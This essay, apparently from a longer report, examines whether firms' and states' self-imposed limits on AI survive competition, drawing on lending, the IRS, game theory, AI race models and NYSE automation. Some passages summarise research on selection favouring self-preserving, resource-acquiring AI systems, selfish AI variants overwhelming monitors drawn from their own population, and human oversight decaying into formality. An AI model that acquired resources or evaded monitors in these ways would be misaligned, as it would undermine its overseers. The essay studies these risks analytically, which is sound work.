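# Whether Self-Imposed Limits on AI Survive Competition

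## What a self-imposed limit is and how competition can end it

A self-imposed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a firm's or state's own rule against using AI, or using it fully, where it could gain by doing so. For example, a lender might let software approve loans but require a member of staff to decide every refusal. An applicant with a patchy credit record then waits until somebody has read the file, while a rival's software answers the same applicant in seconds. The lender can keep its rule and bear the cost, or drop the rule and match the rival. Keeping the rule may ruin the business if borrowers care mostly about speed, but otherwise the rule may last for decades.

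Lenders close to both descriptions exist. Upstart, a US lending marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that its staff don't intervene in over 90% of its loans. The credit-scoring company FICO, which sells automation software, claims in *Loan Origination Automation* that one client, AU Small Finance Bank, cut its turnaround from two days to 20 seconds for a quarter of its customers. It also claims that slow lenders lose their safest borrowers to faster ones. At the other extreme, Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, found one US car lender, Fifth Third Bank, that relied on people alone for underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms. Many lenders sit in between. Their software approves the easy applications, rejects the plainly risky ones and passes the rest to a credit analyst.

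Whoever keeps a limit may give up money, speed, market share or military effect. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) measured part of that loss for lenders. In its randomized experiment in car lending, algorithmic underwriting brought 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones. A rule that only people may refuse a loan sends them those harder applications, so its cost per application may be higher than the experiment's average.

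The COVID-19 pandemic reversed the comparison. Khoei compared loans just above and just below the credit scores at which two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, shifted sharply towards automation. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed alike at those scores. Afterwards the automated loans defaulted more often, apparently because the models had been trained on data from calmer years while human underwriters tightened their terms. That estimate rests on two lenders and on fairly high credit scores. In a broader but weaker comparison, between fully automated lenders and mixed ones, the damage was mainly among borrowers with low incomes and low scores, the riskier end of the market where Jansen and colleagues had found that human underwriters performed worst. Keeping underwriters therefore costs a lender money in ordinary years but may reduce its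 losses in a bad one.

### Reserved decisions and excluded objectives

The lender's rule about refusals is a reserved decision, one that the lender keeps for a person although a machine could make it. A state reserves a decision when it insists that a human give the order to launch a nuclear weapon. The other kind of limit is an excluded objective, something a firm refuses to make a target for its systems. A social media company excludes an objective when it declines to optimize its software for longer visits, even if the software chooses everything users see.

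To optimize something is to choose a measure of it and adjust whatever one controls to make that measure as high as possible. A lender that optimizes profit per loan might score past applicants, test different cut-off scores on their records, and adopt the one that would have earned the most. A clerk could do this on paper, but software does it faster and with many more variables. Anything the measure omits, such as whether a refused applicant understood the reason, affects the outcome only if it also changes the measure.

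Some people want to keep certain goods out of this process because the measure tends to replace the good. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two friends on a European holiday who skipped the opera because it offered too few steps for their fitness trackers, and cancelled dinners when they had missed their daily step goals. Nguyen suspects that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous (2026) in *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen describes the general pattern, in which a person with rich and subtle values meets a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and "the simplified version takes over."

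A somewhat different case for reserving decisions for people appears in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, where the Pope warns against fully delegating decisions on employment, credit and public services to systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". On this view, a machine's refusal lacks these qualities even when it is accurate. But Jansen and colleagues found that the software's advantage was larger where staff had more room to serve their own interests at the lender's expense, and a borrower may reasonably prefer a decision made by a consistent formula to one that depends on an official's mood.

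A single firm can hold both kinds of limit. Handelsbanken's *What is relationship banking?* tells the Swedish bank's British customers that key decisions are made by local staff, "not by automated systems", and that its teams have no sales targets and do not work for bonuses. An older article in Retail Banker International said that local branch managers made around 94% of credit decisions, and that a few staff in investment banking and asset management could still earn bonuses.

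A state can exclude an objective, as the US did for its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A 1998 law forbids IRS managers to judge enforcement staff by records of enforcement results, such as dollars collected or property seized, or to set quotas based on those results. Congress wanted staff to decide each case on its facts instead of trying to meet a statistical goal. The law applies to managers rather than software, but it has the same form as a platform's refusal to target the time users spend on it.

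The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), checks compliance every year. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) lists 12, 13 and 7 violations of the ban for fiscal years 2021, 2022 and 2023. For 2024 the auditors found none in 3,598 evaluation files, though they examined only three units, which hold 3,914 of the 37,062 employees under the ban. These numbers are small, and the limit has lasted more than a quarter of a century. But managers sometimes used the forbidden figures even though the IRS has no rival. Nguyen's explanation in *Value Capture* is that crisp, clear expressions of value have a "competitive advantage" in private reasoning and in public justification. This competition between ways of thinking inside one organization can weaken the exclusion of an objective even in a monopoly.

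### How a limit ends

People use the word "outcompeted" for several different endings. One is abandonment, in which the lender's directors drop the rule about refusals or weaken it until staff merely sign what the software recommends. The lender stays in business, and its directors have made a choice, perhaps because borrowers were leaving or because a new chief executive wanted lower costs and used the rival as an excuse.

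In displacement, the lender keeps its rule but loses borrowers to the faster rival until it closes or becomes insignificant. The limit then disappears even though nobody at the lender changed their mind. Only displacement counts as being outcompeted in the strict sense, and only if the limit drove the borrowers away, since lenders also fail because of bad loans or expensive offices.

In substitution, the lender keeps its rule and enough customers to survive, while borrowers who want an instant answer go elsewhere. Handelsbanken seems closer to this than to displacement. *About the Group and how we run the Bank* lists 407 branches and meeting places, and the bank reports lower loan losses than its competitors since the early 1990s. Those are the bank's own statements, and its low losses may owe as much to general caution about risk as to branch managers' judgment. Its survival is a modest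 comfort to someone who hopes that no borrower anywhere will face refusal by a machine, because applicants at other lenders still face it.

Some limits rest on a law that binds every rival, and these can end by repeal. For example, only Congress can remove the ban on enforcement quotas at the IRS. After a repeal, each firm must decide again whether to keep the old practice voluntarily. The repeal itself may result from regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep business.

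When one holder of a limit loosens it and this leads others to do the same, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which rivals keep lowering a standard to avoid losing ground until all are worse off. Justice Louis Brandeis described such a race in his 1933 dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*. States had been loosening their corporate law to attract companies, and he called the race one of laxity. The legal scholar William Cary later applied the phrase "race to the bottom" to the same subject. Researchers still disagree about how common such races are between countries. In a race to the top, rivals raise a standard because customers, staff or governments reward the higher one. Handelsbanken advertises its human decisions as a benefit, and if enough borrowers agreed, other banks would have reason to copy it.

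The car lenders Khoei studied showed little sign of racing either toward or away from automation. The share of loans that went through automated systems barely changed between 2018 and 2022, although the technology improved rapidly. Nissan Finance still underwrote more than half its loans manually, while GM Financial, with a similar clientele, relied far more on software. Five years is a short period, and these lenders probably kept underwriters more for business reasons, such as close ties with dealers, than from principle. But a large difference in method persisted in a market where dealers can send one application to many lenders.

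### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of rivals deciding whether to keep a limit. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor separately invites two prisoners to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In the lenders' version below, each cell shows the lender's payoff first and the rival's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

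| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lender drops it** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the rival keeps the limit, the lender gets 4 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If the rival drops the limit, the lender gets 0 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. The lender does better by dropping the limit in both cases, and the rival is in the same position, so both drop it and get 3 each, though each would have got 4 if both had kept it.

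A promise alone does not change the outcome. Suppose the lender makes a unilateral commitment, a promise to keep the limit whatever rivals do. Even if the rival fully believes it, the rival still gets 5 by dropping the limit and 4 by keeping it, so it drops the limit. A conditional commitment, a promise to keep the limit only if rivals keep it too, also fails without some means of enforcement, because whoever makes it gains by breaking it when the rival complies. Setting an example fails as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this point to David Hume, who imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer who is helped first has no selfish reason to return the favour. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

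The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With the encyclopedia's payoffs, the lenders' table becomes:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lender drops it** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Only the reward for dropping the limit alone has changed, from 5 to 3. Each lender now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps the limit or drops it. Both outcomes are stable, but both lenders prefer the one in which they keep the limit. Theorists call this a game of assurance because each lender needs only confidence that the other will comply, not a fine or goodwill, to keep the limit. If one lender visibly keeps the limit first, the other gains by following.

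If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps the limit, the lender gets an average of 4*p* by keeping it and a certain 3 by dropping it, so it should keep the limit only when *p* is above three quarters. A lender that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats the two possibilities as equally likely, should drop it. Game theorists call the outcome in which both drop the limit "risk-dominant" in such a case. With more rivals, the lender needs more confidence in each one. If the benefit requires all of five independent rivals to comply, as when a single polluter can spoil a lake, the lender must be about 94% sure of each.

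Governments can turn the game in the first table into an assurance game by fining lenders that drop the limit. Suppose a regulator sets the fine at 2. A lender that drops the limit alone now gets 3, less than the 4 it gets if both keep it. But if its rival drops the limit, it still does better by dropping it too, getting 1 instead of 0. Each lender therefore still needs confidence that the other will keep the limit. A fine above 3 would make keeping the limit the better choice whatever the rival did.

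Neither table describes a market in which every lender would be better off if all of them dropped the limit. The profits Jansen and colleagues measured suggest that car lending in calm years may be such a market. The lenders would then have no dilemma, and any loss would fall on borrowers who wanted a person to hear them. Lenders' confidence that their rivals would keep the limit would not preserve it, though a law or enough loyal customers might.

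### Questions for each case

To tell these situations apart in practice, one has to ask the same things of a bank as of an air force:

1. What did the holder limit, and who could change the rule?
2. What did keeping it cost?
3. What did rivals and customers do?
4. What ended the limit, or preserved it?

The answer to the first question shows whether the limit could have been abandoned without a change in the law. The second helps rule out easy successes, since a limit that requires no sacrifice will survive any amount of competition. The behaviour of rivals and customers distinguishes displacement from substitution and gives some idea of which game the parties were playing.

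The last question is the hardest because a company that breaks a promise looks better if it says its rivals forced it to. A company that lost customers before it changed the rule has a stronger case than one that only expected to lose them. If another company under the same pressure kept the same rule and prospered, competition alone cannot explain the change.

The eight cases, from stock trading to screenwriting, include both limits that held and limits that decayed, because studying only one kind would overstate or understate the effect of competition. Khoei's estimates have a small version of this problem, since they cover only lenders that made loans both before and after the pandemic began and so omit any lender that left the market in between. Eight cases with contrasting outcomes can't show how often limits survive, but they let us compare the conditions in which some lasted and others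 did not.

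## Why competition might remove every limit, and when it would not

The argument that competition must remove every self-imposed limit is older than modern AI. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler imagined several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. If one is bent on conquest, each neighbour faces one of four outcomes. It may be destroyed, or be conquered and remade for the aggressor's purposes. It may flee to poor land and leave its territory behind. Or it may defend itself successfully, but only by adopting the methods that made the aggressor dangerous. All four outcomes, including successful defence, spread the aggressor's way of life.

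Nobody else in the parable needs to want this result. Schmookler blamed anarchy, the absence of any power above the tribes that could restrain them, and described the process as indifferent to human welfare rather than hostile to it. Customs that help people can also spread if they make a society stronger, as feeding people adequately does. He conceded that competition was only one force in history, and that a trend that increases a society's power may have spread for another reason, since many such trends also help people reach goals unrelated to rivals. Similarly, a company that drops a limit and prospers may have dropped it for a reason other than competition.

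Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* extends this reasoning to markets, elections and science. In one of its examples, rats multiply on an island until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging leaves more survivors. After enough generations no rat makes art, and none has an advantage over the others because they all forage full time. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is a reply to the essay.

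Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argued that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His possible examples included privacy and relative equality. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, described how the pressure spreads. When one group gains an advantage from a new practice, the others eventually adopt it or lose their resources to "the new, more fit group".

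In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to human oversight. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply chains, and companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a new underwriter needs years of training. Firms that foresee automation also have less reason to train underwriters, which makes the human alternative worse.

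In 2023, Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI systems themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, summarize him as arguing that competition among developers can favour systems that tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Lo and Zhao note that AI models already replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power and capital. These conditions are enough for natural selection, even if no system wants to reproduce.

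### The premises

Without the tribes and rats, the argument has five premises:

1. Keeping the limit costs its holder something that affects growth or survival, such as customers, capital or military strength.
2. At least one rival is willing and able to do without the limit.
3. Nobody above the rivals can make all of them keep it.
4. The limit brings no benefit, such as loyal customers or fewer accidents, that makes up for its cost.
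5. The rival's advantage lasts long enough for it to take the limit-keepers' place, or to make them copy it.

If all five conditions are true, the limit disappears whatever its holders prefer. These conditions are more plausible for states than for banks. A bank that loses borrowers can survive for decades with fewer, and its government can impose a rule on every lender. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes states as competing from necessity, because no central authority protects them.

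However, having a government does not guarantee that limits will survive within a country. Schmookler thought that groups within a society also fight for power, and that the winners often write the laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with AI, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, and so weaken the laws that keep people in their jobs.

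### How fast selection works

The speed of the process depends on the cost of the limit. Suppose two groups of firms are alike except that one keeps a limit and, as a result, grows more slowly by *c* a year. If *R*₀ is the starting ratio of the limit-keepers' sales to everyone else's, the ratio after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀e^(−*ct*)

When limit-keepers fall from half the market to a tenth, the ratio of their share to everyone else's falls from 1 to 1/9. If the limit shrinks this ratio at a rate of *c* per year, the fall takes ln 9 / *c* years, which is about 110 years at 2% and 11 years at 20%.

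Over 110 years, chief executives, laws and technologies change many times, so a limit that costs little has plenty of chances to end for reasons other than competition. In three years, a cost of 2% a year takes limit-keepers from 50% of the market to about 48.5%. A company that drops such a limit after three years may blame its rivals, but they will hardly have begun to displace it. Its directors may still have acted on a forecast. People can copy a rival as soon as they expect to lose, so they can abandon a limit long before rivals would displace them.

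Suppose that customers who value the limit add *p* a year to the limit-keepers' growth, through loyalty or higher prices. Only *c* − *p* then matters. If the limit slows growth by 5% a year and customers add back 3%, the limit-keepers' share falls at the slow rate above, taking 110 years to go from half the market to a tenth. If customers add back 7%, the share rises from a tenth to half in the same 110 years. Depending on how many customers want it, a limit can therefore spread even if it slows growth a lot, or slowly die out even if it slows growth only a little.

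Customers differ in how much they care about a limit, so the premium they will pay for it may rise as the companies that keep it shrink to their most loyal customers. Suppose the premium is 1% when these companies hold half the market and 5% when they hold a tenth, and changes evenly in between. If keeping the limit costs 3%, their share falls from half the market to 30% and stops there, because at that point the premium equals the cost. This is substitution, in which the limit survives but companies without it serve the other 70% of the market.

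### Racing to the precipice

A lender can lose ground for years and recover, but frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, may be in something closer to a race with a single prize. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how many safety precautions to take, and has a reason to skimp on them to finish first. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

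A simple model of a race between two teams shows how this can happen. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Both teams know that one is ahead in ability by *d*.

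If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average, or overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader, which is the abler team, wins by keeping its safety at or below that level. With a lead *d* of 0.2 and an enmity *e* of 0.4, its safety can be at most 0.5, and the chance of disaster is at least 50%. At full enmity, with the same lead, the chance is at least 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

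Extra teams add to the danger by narrowing the gap in ability between the best team and the next. If abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a tenth with nine. The gap also shrinks if all teams have nearly the same ability, and the result then depends mostly on who takes the most risk.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this result. Teams that discover a large gap between them compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut corners on safety. In a two-team race with an enmity of 0.5, a known gap of 0.6 lets the leader be perfectly safe, but a known gap of 0.05 limits its safety to 0.1. Openness can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on the gap it reveals. A commenter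 in the online discussion *AI arms race* questioned the model because each team fixes its safety level for the whole race, whereas a real laboratory might become far more careful once its leaders believed their own work was dangerous.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. More firms made the race faster and catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because quitting would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival. For illustration, suppose a firm expects to lose 10 from a catastrophe whether or not it races, and its chance of winning is worth 4. The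 firm is better off racing, because it expects to lose 6 if it races and 10 if it quits.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* also reports a more hopeful result from their model. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, by contrast, a rival takes advantage of such a promise. The results probably differ because the firms in this model choose how fast to go, not just whether to keep a limit, and each has less reason to hurry when the others are slower. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company can quietly reverse it.

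### Limits that pay for themselves

The usual reply to the selection argument is that the limit does bring an offsetting benefit. Carmakers and manufacturers of baby products advertise safety because drivers and parents pay for it. In the growth model, a race to the top requires *p* to be greater than *c*. Once rivals match the first firm's standard, that firm must go further to stay distinctive. Such a race is easier to start when customers can see the limit. A borrower who is refused a loan knows whether a person explained the refusal, but someone using a social media app can't inspect what its software is designed to maximize.

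Part of the premium can come from staff, because some engineers will turn down an employer whose products they consider harmful, or accept lower pay from one they trust. When skilled people are scarce, this hiring advantage can be worth more to a company than the revenue it loses by keeping its limit. But the advantage depends on the company needing those people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose this kind of leverage as AI replaces them.

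Accidents may matter even more. Suppose a limit slows a firm's growth by 2 percentage points a year, but firms without it lose a third of their business in a disaster about once every 20 years. Averaged over 20 years, that loss is ln 1.5 / 20, or about 2% a year, so the two groups grow at about the same rate in the long run. The car lenders that kept human underwriters faced a similar trade-off. But after 19 years without a disaster, firms that kept the limit and began with half the market would have about 41% of it, and their directors might have dropped the limit before a disaster showed its value.

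The calculation also assumes that the firm responsible for a loss bears it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious ones. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

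Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about accidents by treating AI systems as an evolving population. In their model, some copies of a system spend part of their resources helping people, while others spend everything on spreading. Helping normally slows a copy's spread. But all copies of a system share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people may choose to restore the systems that helped them. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour over pure selfishness.

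Help survives selection only if people can identify the helpful systems accurately enough and the systems still need people for much of their repair. Otherwise, selection favours no help at all. Checking which systems helped takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Customers of a firm that keeps a limit face the same temptation, because whoever pays more to support the limit bears the whole cost, while other people enjoy much of the benefit.

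Penalizing rivals that ignore a limit can help preserve it, just as rewarding those that keep it can. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares AI variants that leave a share *x* of resources to people with selfish variants that leave nothing. Monitors catch a selfish variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Selfish variants spread if the expected penalty, *σq*, is less than *x*. If generous variants give up 20% of resources, and monitors have an 80% chance of catching a selfish variant and removing half of its resources, the expected penalty is 40%. This exceeds the 20% that generous variants give up, so they persist.

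But if the monitors come from the population they watch, detection weakens as selfish variants spread. With these numbers, the selfish variants take over once they make up more than half the population. An industry's self-policing might collapse in the same way. Members report the occasional cheat while most of them comply, but once most are cheating, few are left to report anyone. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside.

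### Cooperation, outside force and spare money

Rivals can also agree to keep a limit. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield have set out conditions for such cooperation between AI developers, and the lenders' payoffs in the previous section show what these conditions must achieve. Each lender needs confidence that the other will comply, which inspections can provide. It helps if both gain a lot by keeping the limit, or if both would suffer badly from dropping it together, for example because a scandal at either would bring harsh regulation on the whole industry. It also helps if a lender loses little when the other cheats and gains little by cheating itself. Frequent inspections reduce both the loss and the gain, because a cheat then has only weeks to poach borrowers.

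Rivals that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose from cheating. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for AI laboratories to share computing power and data. It would charge a Pigouvian fee, which equals the harm an activity imposes on others. Here, that harm is the added risk of catastrophe from faster progress. In the model, laboratories deal honestly because those that cheat lose access to profitable future deals. This result holds only if direct deals between laboratories are costly and the gains from sharing are much larger than the fee. The intermediary must also start work before AI progress becomes too rapid.

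States have no regulator above them, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect voluntary industry pauses to end the race between states. They rely on threats instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by physically attacking its data centres. Such threats might prevent an extreme bid for power, but they would do little to preserve a smaller limit, such as a rule that a person must approve each military strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe careful integration of AI into military command as increasingly essential, and they list meaningful human control over it among the hard problems.

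A firm can sometimes afford a limit. A firm that earns 10% on its capital, reinvests half and pays out the rest grows at 5% a year. If a limit reduces its earnings to 8%, it can still reinvest an amount equal to 5% of its capital and pay its owners 3% instead of 5%. The firm grows as fast as before, so competition does not select against the limit. A family or a foundation may accept the lower payout for generations, but ordinary shareholders may sell to somebody who won't.

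Market power provides this kind of slack, since a firm with few rivals can charge more and lose fewer customers when it is slow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources for each firm lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raise the risk if it is above that level. This suggests a policy of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, though it would give a few companies a great deal of power and might leave customers worse off in other ways. Slack also makes a limit possible without guaranteeing it, as the lapses at the tax agency showed.

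Nintil replies to Alexander that the trap depends on people being completely selfish, and that if they are only about 95% selfish, that is nearly enough to escape it. This is more convincing for customers and owners than for the firms between them, because a generous manager still falls behind competitors if nobody rewards the limit. But if customers will pay slightly more and owners will accept slightly lower returns, together they can cover a limit that costs 2% a year, though not one that costs 20%.

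### The case for letting limits go

Some limits may deserve to disappear. Schmookler argued against a "commonsense theory" of history, in which people keep looking for better ways to meet their needs and replace old practices when they find them. But he accepted that antibiotics, silk and the idea of liberty could spread this way, without a conqueror. A lender that stops sending refusals to its staff may likewise have learned what the car-lending experiment found, that software judges risky applicants better than staff do.

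The argument is stronger when mistakes can kill people. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to read every scan, although software alone misses fewer tumours. That limit harms the hospital's patients, and a rival that drops it and attracts those patients helps them. The hospital's staff may believe they are protecting patients when the rule mainly protects their jobs or standing. Competition can expose such a rule when the people who benefit from it would never review it themselves.

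This defence works best when the person affected is also the person choosing. Patients can pick a hospital, but a refused borrower does not choose the lender's method and may never learn what it was. One test is whether a firm would keep the limit if every rival had to keep it too. A firm that would still drop it thinks the rule is bad, while a firm that would accept a common rule is under pressure from rivals. Bueno de Mesquita offers this pressure as one explanation for why AI companies call for regulation while they race, since common rules would make them less likely to have to sacrifice safety. A firm may also drop a limit out of greed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics, and a company with no rivals can still accept a known risk for profit.

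How people use machines can also change how the two compare. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Supervisors approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, and long use can weaken the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Some of this evidence comes from users' own reports. If it is right, a firm can officially reserve a decision for a person even as that person's role becomes a formality. A later comparison would then show that the person adds nothing, which would give the firm a good argument for removing the safeguard, even though its own way of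 working had made the safeguard ineffective.

### What each explanation predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about the cases, and more than one can be true of the same limit.

| Explanation | What the cases should show |
|---|---|
| Selection removes limits | Holders lose ground before the limit goes, and lose it faster where the limit costs more. |
| A race for one large prize removes them | Limits weaken when rivals draw level, even at the leading firm. A long lead protects them. |
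| Limits can pay | Holders gain customers or staff, or avoid losses that hit their rivals, and some rivals copy them. Visible limits do best. |
| Agreement or law preserves them | The limit lasts as long as somebody enforces it on everyone, and weakens soon after enforcement stops. |
| Slack preserves them | The limit survives at a real cost until the owners or the finances change. |
| Some limits deserve to go | Holders drop the limit even without pressure from rivals, and the people it protected do better and don't ask for it back. |

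The survival of limits so far is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues than against Schmookler, because their prediction concerns AI that can do most human work. They expect the cost of keeping people involved to rise as the machines improve, and the reward for doing so to shrink. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and wages and other payments for labour account for around 60%. If labour's share fell sharply and nothing replaced the lost income, customers who wanted a human decision would have less money to pay for one. The best tests of their argument are therefore cases in which machines improved greatly while the limit stayed in place.

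## Stock trading: human market makers and the race for speed

The selection argument fits stock trading better than it fits lending. Many venues trade the same shares, customers can switch between them instantly, and the first trader to react to news often takes the whole profit. In the early 2000s, people on a trading floor still handled most trades in the largest US companies, but by the end of the decade software handled nearly all of them.

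The key people on the floor were market makers. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell a share, so an investor who wants to sell does not have to wait for one who wants to buy. A market maker who bids $9.99 and asks $10.01 earns two cents each time they buy from one investor and sell to another. Investors bear the cost of this gap, called the spread. The market maker risks a loss if the share's value changes while the old prices are still on offer. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each share had one market maker with special duties, the specialist, who stood among the brokers, quoted prices and matched their orders.

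### How the floor lost its place

The exchange could have automated the floor earlier, with approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. But a federal rule protected the floor by preventing other venues from simply ignoring a better price on the NYSE, even if somebody there took ten seconds to respond. In 2005 the SEC withdrew this protection from manual quotes, and in October 2006 the NYSE began to offer fully automated trading.

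The NYSE's share of trading in the stocks listed on it fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Half the jobs on the floor disappeared, according to Cayman Compass' *New York stock exchange shrinks as rivals take over trades*. The specialists' successors took part in only 8.4% of trading in January 2009, their highest level in almost three years, according to the exchange's parent company, NYSE Euronext (2009). They also relied on software. Trading continued when COVID-19 closed the floor for two months in 2020.

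Cayman Compass reported in late 2009 that the NYSE's share had been about 75% nearly four years earlier, so the floor had lost little business when the exchange committed itself to automation. The exchange acted because it expected competition to take that business. One of those involved later told the SEC Historical Society that the exchange started down that path "because we were going to have to go there." Much of the loss came afterwards. On a count that seems to include a sister electronic exchange, the company's share was 58.4% in January 2008, 42.3% a year later and 36% by late 2009.

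The exchange therefore abandoned its limit before rivals had displaced it, but automating did not save its dominance. The fall from 79% to 25% is a poor measure of how much human trading hurt the NYSE, because the exchange had stopped relying on it for most of that decline. The specialists and brokers were almost completely displaced. The new rule and the electronic rivals both contributed, the rule by letting those rivals use their speed.

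### Why a slow market maker loses

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explained why speed is worth so much even when nobody has private information. In their model, investors arrive at random to buy or sell, and trading firms compete to serve them. Everybody sees the same public signal of a share's value, such as the price of a closely related asset. One firm acts as market maker, and the events after a jump in value run as follows:

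1. The signal jumps, so the market maker's quote is now stale.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel it.
3. At the same moment, every other firm sends an order to trade at the old price.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

With *N* equally fast firms, the market maker's message arrives first only one time in *N*, and a market maker slower than its rivals never gets there first. When a rival's message arrives first, the rival "snipes" the quote, buying shares at the old price when they are now worth more, or selling them when they are now worth less.

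To survive, the market maker must charge investors enough to cover these losses. If *s* is the spread, investors place *a* orders a day, and the value jumps *b* times a day by an amount *J* larger than half the spread, then competition between firms leads to

*a* × *s*/2 = *b* × (*J* − *s*/2)

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the total prize from stale quotes. Suppose investors place 400 orders a day for 100 shares each, and the share's value jumps by 5 cents 100 times a day. Half the spread is then 1 cent. Each successful snipe of 100 shares earns 4 cents a share, or $4, so the prize is $400 a day, or $100,000 over a year of 250 trading days. Investors pay the same amount through the spread.

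Suppose four firms share this business equally and earn $25,000 each. A faster data link goes on sale for $20,000 a year. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and makes $80,000 after paying for the link, while its rivals make nothing. If all four buy it, each is as likely to win as before but makes only $5,000. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the others do, so the firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the lenders. The remaining profit then attracts a fifth firm. Each of the five earns $20,000 and spends all of it on the link.

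A firm that refuses the link can still act as market maker, but it collects $100,000 from investors and loses the same amount to snipers, so it only breaks even before paying salaries. If it widens its spread to cover them, investors trade with a cheaper rival. A person who needs even a second to react is in the same position, so a human market maker could not stay in business here by working harder or accepting a somewhat lower income.

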